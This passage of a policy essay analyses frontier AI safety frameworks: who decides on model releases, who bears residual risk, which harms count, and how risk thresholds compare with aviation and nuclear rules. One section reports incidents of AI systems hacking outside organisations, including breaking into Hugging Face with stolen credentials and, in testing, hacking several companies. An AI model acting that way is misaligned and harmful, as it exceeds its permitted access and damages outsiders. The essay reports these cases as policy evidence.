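# Who bears the risks of frontier AI releases: decision rights and the legitimacy of company safety frameworks

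## What a safety framework is and how it distributes risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build these models and offer them as chatbots, coding tools and services that other firms build into their own products. A model good enough to help a biologist or a security engineer may also help someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a company's network. Since 2023, a dozen developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

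Safety frameworks matter mainly because they govern release, which means making a model available outside the company, to everyone or to chosen organisations. Several also cover internal use, meaning the training, testing and everyday work that happens before or without release. Little else has governed release or internal use in the United States. Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

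*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an early paper on how governments and researchers could grade these frameworks, divides a typical one into four parts. The company works out how its models could lead to catastrophe, gathers evidence about what they can do, sets safeguards for each level of ability, and arranges oversight to hold itself to the plan. The aim is to keep risk to an "acceptable" level, but the paper adds that there is no universal standard for this, so each developer sets its own.

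### The release rule, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the clearest version of the rule. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but the 2025 text shows well how the parts fit together.

A safety framework begins with a test for a dangerous ability. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every new frontier model and decides beforehand which scores would be a warning. Its biology tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and check, for example, whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users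 may later find ways to extract more. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.

The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores together with the other information it has.

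A threshold can take effect before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, in its preliminary judgement, it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment.

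For each plausible route to harm, OpenAI then picks a safeguard, a way to measure whether it works and a pass mark. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, limiting who has access, or guarding the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and a thief could run them without restrictions. At the High level, safeguards must be in place before release. The Critical level also requires them during development, and until OpenAI has worked out what would be adequate, its guideline is to halt further development of the model.

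The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls it the "leftover risk", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar step from Meta's framework. Residual risk is never zero, because tests miss abilities and attackers keep looking for prompts that get around a refusal. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard against the misuse of its models for known chemical and biological weapons, but does not guarantee this because attackers adapt.

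Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions, such as narrower access. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice. By November 2026, the company had extended these checks over the whole life of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. It also gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

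The test at this last step is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) quoted a simpler rule from OpenAI's first framework. The company would score each model after safeguards on a four-level scale and could deploy only those at "medium" or below, though OpenAI still decided what "medium" meant.

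### From a proposal to a legal duty

The idea for safety frameworks came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later.

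METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI among the companies that had promised to publish a framework but had not yet done so.

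All twelve documents contain safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development; Cohere's has neither. The rule described above therefore appears only in the fuller frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even among these, companies define their risk tiers differently and promise different remedies, so one may commit to deleting a model's weights where another would only pause.

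Legislators have since built on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have taken up the model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define risk tiers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. Legally enforced commitments are worth more than ones a company can quietly drop, but the Californian law still leaves developers to design their own risk management and the government to check their claims.

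The developer can also rewrite the promise. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful rivals might set the pace. It now publishes regular reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

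### Who carries what is left

The company's work is largely technical until it has estimated the residual risk. Accepting that risk is different, because most of the people who will live with it take no part in the decision. Many are outsiders, meaning people and organisations that bear a model's risks but are neither its developer nor its customers.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026 that show how this happens in practice. An OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test of its cyber abilities. These incidents are better evidence of who bears the risk than of how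 large it is, because the harms were small compared with the catastrophes that frameworks exist to prevent. The Anthropic and Google cases arose in testing, so a decision about internal use can put outsiders at risk well before any decision about release.

Safeguards also distribute burdens. A filter that blocks questions about viruses protects the public but hinders honest virologists, and a month's delay costs the developer sales. Delay can also harm patients. Anthropic (2026) expects frontier models to bring faster scientific discovery and better healthcare, and if that is right, every postponement leaves some patients worse off. Still, a company's incentives lean toward early release, because it bears all of the revenue lost by waiting but only part of the damage from releasing too early, through lawsuits, lost trust and whatever its own staff suffer along with everyone else.

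A release can produce a net gain overall and still leave outsiders worse off. Suppose a hypothetical release is worth $10 billion to the developer and its customers and $1 billion to outsiders, but carries a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would cost outsiders $500 billion. (OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.) The expected loss from the attack is $5 billion, so the world as a whole gains $6 billion while outsiders lose $4 billion. Suppose also that a safeguard would halve the chance of the attack but cost the developer $3 billion in delayed sales. It would reduce outsiders' expected net loss to $1.5 billion, but a company that looked only at the total would reject it because the overall gain would fall to $5.5 billion.

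Anthropic has adopted the test of whether benefits exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". This is a more generous standard than the company's own profit, because it requires Anthropic to count harm to strangers. But the test adds up benefits and costs across everyone, so release after release can pass it while the same people lose each time.

The table lists the main groups. "Home" is the country where the developer has its headquarters, which for most of these companies is the United States. The last column covers decision rights, meaning the recognised power to make, veto or reverse a decision, in this case the decision to release.

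| Group | What it may gain | What it may lose | What say it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and its investors | Revenue, a higher share price, a lead over rivals | Sales during a delay; money and reputation after an accident | Executives decide and the board oversees them; investors can withhold capital or use what votes their shares carry |
| Customers | Better tools, including tools for defending their own systems | Time and money when a model refuses honest work, fails, or disappears at short notice | They can refuse to buy or move to a rival, but cannot veto a release |
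| Outsiders at home | Medical and scientific advances, even if they never use the model | Health, savings or public services after an attack or accident | They vote for legislators and can read what the law makes companies publish |
| People in other countries | The same advances, where these reach them and they can afford them | The same things, in some places with weaker public defences | Europeans have rules of their own; many others have no formal channel |
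| Future people | Knowledge and wealth that they inherit | Their lives or their freedom of choice, if the damage is irreversible | None, unless someone alive now speaks for them |

The rows overlap, since a nurse who pays for one company's chatbot is an outsider to every other company's model. The first group's stakes are the easiest to quantify. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to KTVU. Further down the table, people have less say, but their possible losses are just as large. Outsiders at home sometimes have a government that steps in. CNA reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, but a farmer in Kenya has no vote in US elections. Anthropic's policy considers future people, at least by implication, since one of its thresholds concerns sabotage by an AI system that would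 irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. However, nobody in the process has the job of representing them.

### Low, fair and authorised

People arguing about releases often conflate three questions: whether the risk is low, whether it is fairly shared, and whether the decider had the right to decide. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. A very small risk is unfair if it always falls on people who gain nothing. Even if everyone shares a risk and its benefits equally, the company may have had no authorisation to impose it. And an elected government acting within its powers can approve something reckless.

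Developers use safety frameworks mostly to try to estimate how large a risk is, and they have an advantage here because they know their models best. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this is one reason why California's law lets them design their own risk management. But knowing how often a filter fails does not tell an engineer how much danger a stranger should accept for someone else's benefit, or give the engineer standing to accept it on the stranger's behalf. Companies have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable, either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to get developers to apply their criteria for accepting risk consistently enough for others to compare them.

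Private firms often impose risks on strangers without a vote, as a defender of the AI companies could point out. Carmakers do this when they sell a new car, but they work within safety rules set by a public authority. The problem of legitimacy is what could replace such rules, or justify a company in acting without them. Legitimacy is the standing that gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others, whether or not the decision turns out well.

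In fully autonomous self-improvement, AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI wrote in a September 2026 post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, that whether to pursue this must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". The company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers the same ability as one of three categories of severe risk. Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions.

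## Which harms a framework counts

A model can pass every test in a safety framework and still cause harm the tests don't cover. A developer has to choose which harms to track before it measures anything, and that choice determines whose losses can delay a release.

Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in dangerous ways. Few cover discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Some scientific reviews draw a similar boundary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI ability. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed, but they could point to a United Nations panel that examines such broader concerns. No such panel takes over the release decision when a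 company leaves a harm out of its framework.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI publishes its rule for choosing, so outsiders can examine it. Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the model to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the ability closely.
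- **Severe:** the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, and some very large risks do not. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands, yet in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from its tracked categories to a second list of "research categories", partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the company cannot study it fully. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for research categories but sets no High or Critical threshold for them.

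Discrimination is excluded for other reasons. Suppose a hiring tool marks down older applicants. Anyone can measure the bias by submitting matched CVs, but the harm is lost jobs rather than deaths, human recruiters already had the same bias before 2021, and a court can order compensation.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that such a framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. A danger that nobody has yet described cannot meet the criteria. OpenAI partly addresses this by reviewing its list of risks periodically and when it learns something significant.

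The severity line is the hardest of the five to justify. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used nearly the same figures. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found no rigorous argument for them, including for choosing thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or tens of thousands. She treated this as a question about who has the power to put a value on human life, and warned that a developer could argue for a higher figure to place its own model in a lower risk class. Anthropic also counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which excludes harm that builds up through many steps or many models, such as misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions.

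The unit a framework uses to measure harm matters as well as the number. Counting deaths and dollars works fairly well for a pandemic or a power cut, but poorly for a manipulated election, where the main loss is that voters no longer choose their government.

### How persuasion left the list and came back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion was a concern partly because strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce it at almost no cost.

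OpenAI graded persuasion on a four-step scale. A model at Medium could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece. One at High could match someone able to shift national opinion, which OpenAI thought could "dramatically affect elections". One at Critical could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. As with the other risks, the framework allowed deployment only at Medium or below. OpenAI called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and expected to add to it.

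Sixteen months later, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. Its recent models had already reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and a rise to High would have blocked a release under the old rule. The documents do not establish that OpenAI removed the category to escape that limit. OpenAI dropped the Medium ceiling for every category at the same time, so a High score in persuasion would no longer have barred release even if the category had stayed.

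OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned the risk instead to the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not go through the five criteria one by one. Measurability does not explain the removal well, since the company had been scoring its models on persuasion for over a year. Severity explains it better, because the 2023 text referred to severe harm to "many individuals", and the 2025 text replaced this with thousands of people dead or gravely injured.

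In Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies dropped risks from their guidelines just as AI systems were "inching up" on those risks. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue.

The category returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for Californian and European law. The term includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that harmful manipulation is one of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

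| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI wrote it | Own policy | Own policy | To meet Californian and EU requirements |
| Severity line | Severe harm or death of "many individuals", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident |
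| Main categories | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Four levels; no deployment above Medium | Outside the framework | Listed, without levels |

The legal document's threshold for deaths is at most a twentieth of the one in OpenAI's own 2025 policy, and its threshold for financial damage is at most a hundredth. It also requires a weaker causal link, since a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

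But manipulation came back without a threshold. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories and publishes three tiers of ability for each. It publishes no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is so new. That reason is weak, because OpenAI had a four-step scale for a closely related risk in 2023, and it published its loss-of-control tiers even though it describes most of them as exploratory too. Nuclear threats are also back on the list, as part of CBRN, but the CBRN tiers describe biological and chemical abilities.

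### Maynard's comparison of four companies

OpenAI's record might be unusual. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard, extends the comparison to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Maynard read the safety and compliance documents that the four companies published between 2023 and 2026. Because the documents are dated and archived, he could compare the harms a company lists voluntarily with those it lists when a regulator requires it to. He calls the gap between the two lists the "safety differential".

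Acute harms that a company can quantify appear in both kinds of document. Harmful manipulation appears, often in fluent detail, where the law compels disclosure, but most of the self-chosen frameworks omit it. Maynard calls the harms that drop out "orphan risks" and infers four filters that decide which ones survive:

- measurability, or whether the company can put a number on the harm
- severity, or whether the harm is large enough
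- auditability, or whether someone could check how the company handled it
- competitive cost, or what managing it would cost the company against its rivals

OpenAI's published criteria directly confirm the first two. The other two are less certain because a company is unlikely to write "too expensive to manage" in a policy, so readers have to infer them from what is missing. Competitive cost is at least a plausible reason for leaving out persuasion. Advertisers, salespeople and fundraisers all want persuasive text, so a strict limit would affect ordinary paying customers, whereas a limit on help with nerve agents affects hardly any.

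The paper is a preprint. Maynard spent two days getting Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to draft a paper on the subject, then three days rewriting it without the model. Because Anthropic is one of the four companies compared, the findings should be checked against the original documents. OpenAI's documents confirm his account of the persuasion category. The company removed and restored it when he says it did, and openly stated the legal purpose of the document that restored it. Maynard adds that there is little evidence the danger rose suddenly between 2025 and 2026, and that the influence of regulators had changed instead.

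But the gap between the two lists could mean either that the companies chose too few harms or that the regulators chose too many. Legislators also disagree among themselves. Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that a draft of the EU code had made testing for disinformation voluntary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes a Chinese classification that includes "cognitive" and "ethical" risks, so a different public authority would produce a different list. Maynard would instead define risk as a threat to something people value, which would include harms that a count of deaths and dollars leaves out.

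### Who lives below the severity line

Many of the harms that frameworks don't count are already happening. Criminals use AI systems for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented but found little systematic data on how common or serious they are. This lack of data puts victims at a disadvantage, because a company can truthfully say that it has no good measure of the harm.

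Small losses can also add up without counting as a severe event. Suppose a model helps fraudsters take $2,000 from each of a million people over a year. The total is $2 billion, far below OpenAI's 2025 threshold. It exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the 2026 document, but it would probably not count as a single incident because it comes from many separate frauds.

Manipulation also harms some people more than others. Courtney Radsch, a researcher quoted by Goldman and Kahn, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and those living in authoritarian states. Few of these people have any influence over an American company. A pandemic, by contrast, would threaten the developer's own staff and investors too. A high severity threshold therefore tends to include harms that the decision-makers would share and exclude some that fall almost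 entirely on others.

### Whether a usage policy can do the same job

The companies give reasonable grounds for leaving out less severe harms. OpenAI says that its other safety measures deal with many harms below its framework's threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says that it sharpened its thresholds to pick out the threats that need the strictest governance. A list of every harm would be hard to act on, and work on minor harms such as rude chatbots would leave safety teams less time for severe ones such as pathogens.

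Leaving some harms out of the framework may make little difference. For example, a company can forbid its models to produce any sexual images of children. A capability threshold would add nothing to a total ban, although published figures on how often the ban fails would still be useful.

Persuasion is harder, because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought it sensible to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, since it is difficult to evaluate before release. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics, and that success in the lab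 probably does not yet carry over to the real world. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may catch influence operations better than tests before it. This makes sense, because a persuasive paragraph can look harmless until someone notices that many fake accounts are posting it.

Even so, a usage policy sets limits on customers that the company enforces after release, whereas a threshold sets requirements that the company itself must meet beforehand. Without a threshold for manipulation, no test result obliges OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards against it or delay a model. Maynard found that OpenAI's measures against persuasion were real but discretionary, with no response promised in advance and no public record of successive versions. Outsiders who suspect that the company has relaxed its efforts have no published standard to hold it to.

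Thresholds also help direct money and staff. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Astra neared the Critical level for cyberattack, OpenAI took on new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead. No score on persuasion could trigger a comparable response. The Model Spec, one of the places OpenAI moved persuasion to, is partly aspirational. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 to make human agency one of five core values, but said that current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

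Persuasion is hard to test before release, which is a good reason not to rely on a laboratory score, but a company could still set a threshold based on what it sees after release. OpenAI already investigates influence operations that use its products. It could announce in advance how many operations it would have to find, or how large an audience they would have to reach, before it restricted a model.

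## How a threshold sets an acceptable level of risk

After choosing which harms to track, a company must decide how much risk of each it will accept. A risk threshold sets that level directly by limiting how likely a harm of a given severity may be over a given period. For example, it might allow a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 a year that a model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold instead describes what the model can do, such as help a novice make a known pathogen, without specifying how often anyone would use that help or how many people would die.

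According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), AI companies had written capability thresholds by 2024 but had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The paper treats capability as a proxy for risk, useful mainly because it is easier to test. Training compute is an even rougher proxy, and the EU's AI Act uses it only to identify models for closer scrutiny. The paper proposes that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then set capability thresholds based on that decision.

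### Working back from risk to ability

Let R(c, s) be the yearly probability that a model with capability c, released with safeguards s, causes harm of at least the chosen severity. The risk threshold, p, is the highest value of R that the company will accept. The capability threshold is the highest c at which R stays at or below p with only ordinary safeguards. Above that threshold, the company needs stronger safeguards that bring R down to p or below, or it has to stop.

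*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a three-way relationship in which any two quantities determine the third. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a cybersecurity benchmark needs a certain level of information security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

A hypothetical case from biology shows the steps:

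1. The company sets a risk threshold. Its model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.
2. It builds a risk model, which maps the path from the ability to the harm. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make such a weapon. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 2 million.
3. Experts judge which test score corresponds to that increase. Suppose the answer is 40% of a set of laboratory problems. That score becomes the capability threshold.
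4. A new model solves 60% of the problems, and the experts think it would raise each group's chance by 1 in 200,000. Across 20 groups, the added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. This is ten times the limit, so the safeguards have to stop nine attempts in ten.

The 1,000 deaths and the 1 in 100,000 in the first step are value judgements that can't be derived from biology. The company also has to decide whose deaths count. American nuclear regulators look at the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think the area may have to be unlimited for AI, because a cyberattack can hit any connected system in the world. The company must also choose a period. A limit on harm within 12 months fits a company's business cycle, but it would miss a weapons project that takes several years.

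A model that helps attackers may also speed up vaccine research, which raises the question of how to weigh benefits against risks. Shipping regulators have tried to do this with a ratio of benefits to deaths. They took aviation as an industry with a good safety record, estimated its benefits from company revenue, worked out how much benefit had to accompany each death, and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue doesn't capture much of the value of a scientific advance. The ratio also doesn't account for whether the people who benefit are the ones who die.

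The later, more technical steps also involve value judgments. If experts cannot agree whether 20 groups or 200 are trying to make a weapon, the company has to decide whether it would rather risk delaying a useful product by guessing too high or exposing strangers to harm by guessing too low. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises erring on the side of safety and building a margin into the threshold.

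Starting from risk can lead to looser rules. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to mass harm, not how likely that was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, for instance when the people who would misuse the capability have no access to the model.

In 2024, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* made an early attempt to supply the missing numbers. It tentatively suggested that a model should move into the fourth of Anthropic's safety levels at a yearly probability, before any safeguards, of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion. The range was so wide that two companies could both have followed the advice and set limits that differed by a factor of a million.

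### The wording that companies use instead

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, finds two tests in its members' frameworks. The first is whether a model has a given ability, and the second is whether a model that has it is safe enough, with its safeguards, to release or train further. The second test is the natural place for a limit on probability, but the companies use phrases there instead of numbers. The table takes Anthropic's wording from its current policy and the OpenAI and Amazon wording from the Forum. Google DeepMind's wording comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

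| Company | Test for going ahead | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | How large an increase is significant |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much risk may remain |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | A corporate governance body finds the safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) to be "adequate" | What makes the case adequate |
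| Amazon (as the Forum quotes it) | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", for example by stopping malicious users from reliably drawing out the ability | How often an attacker may succeed |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a level of damage but no probability, so it is only half of a risk threshold. Anthropic likewise describes the novel biological and chemical weapons it worries about as ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and it doesn't define "significantly". This is a problem because the word may refer to a relative increase, and the harm from a relative increase depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

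Anthropic recommends the standard in the table to the whole industry but does not commit to meeting its full set of recommendations alone. It has abandoned its promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which was a risk threshold without a number. The company now weighs benefits against risks, which sets no upper limit on risk because a large enough expected benefit could justify any risk.

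When Anthropic announced the new policy, it said its regular reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Under the policy itself, those reports should give reasoning and conclusions about each threat and about the overall risk, but they do not have to include a figure. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

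### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

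The unit a risk limit applies to matters as much as the number. If 10,000 planes were in the air at every moment, the same rule would permit a catastrophic failure about once every 11 years. Risks would add up in the same way under a limit on each AI release. Suppose a dozen companies each had five models in service, and each model carried a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of disaster. The combined risk would be about 1 in 1,700 a year, even though every model met the limit. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The FAA replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which kept the total roughly the same but made it explicit.

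The UK nuclear regulator applies two thresholds to the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This limits when a company can use expense as an excuse, though critics call the rule vague and blame it for excessive caution.

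In the middle band, a safety measure can be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it saves. The hypothetical safeguard in the first section failed a test of total gain because it cost the developer $3 billion in sales and spared outsiders only $2.5 billion in expected losses. Under the British rule, the developer would probably have to adopt it, since $3 billion is hardly out of proportion to $2.5 billion.

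Regulators chose these numbers rather than deriving them scientifically. Koessler and colleagues found that some regulators had looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, but few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries or countries, which may explain why so many use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual. The numbers have authority because a public body adopted them, in some cases after consulting the public, and applies them to every firm in the industry.

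### One person's risk and a thousand deaths

Suppose the company in the biology example released its new model without the stronger safeguards. Each year, the release would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that all the victims would live in one country of 50 million.

The average person's yearly risk of dying is the chance of the attack multiplied by the share of the population it would kill:

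1/10,000 × 1,000/50,000,000 = 2 in a billion

This is one five-hundredth of the level that the UK regards as broadly acceptable near a nuclear plant, so the release easily meets the standard for individual risk.

Many regulators apply a separate test to societal risk, the chance that a single event kills a large number of people. They often draw the limit as a line on a graph of permitted yearly frequency against number of deaths, so that larger disasters have to be rarer. For the transport of dangerous goods, British authorities have treated a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable, and a 1 in a million chance as acceptable. The release's risk is exactly at the unacceptable level, 100 times the acceptable one.

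Switzerland's environment office is far stricter about fixed installations and tunnels. It considers even a 1 in a billion chance of 1,000 deaths unacceptable, and the release's risk is 100,000 times higher. The two countries' limits cover different activities, so part of the gap may come from how much each limit covers. Even so, a company that promised to follow "the standards of other industries" could choose among very different limits.

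The two kinds of test give different results because an average spreads the deaths across everyone at risk. In a country of 50 million, an attack with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance would have to kill 500,000 people to reach the one-in-a-million line for individuals. It would reach the 1 in 10,000 line, where the risk becomes unacceptable, only if it killed the entire population. The effect is stronger for a product that puts the whole world at risk.

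Regulators can make a limit on individual risk fairer by applying it to the people most at risk. American rules for oil and gas facilities, for example, set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. For an AI release, the people most at risk might be hospital patients during a cyberattack or residents of a crowded city during an epidemic. But nobody can identify them in advance, as a regulator can identify the people who live near a power station, so a limit on societal risk is more useful for AI.

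### Kent's argument about risks to everyone

The physicist Adrian Kent applied the idea of societal risk to an extreme case in a debate about particle colliders. Before Brookhaven, an American laboratory, started a new collider in 2000, some people worried that it might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that the Moon and the stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. From this, one group calculated that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and several commentators considered that figure reassuring enough by itself.

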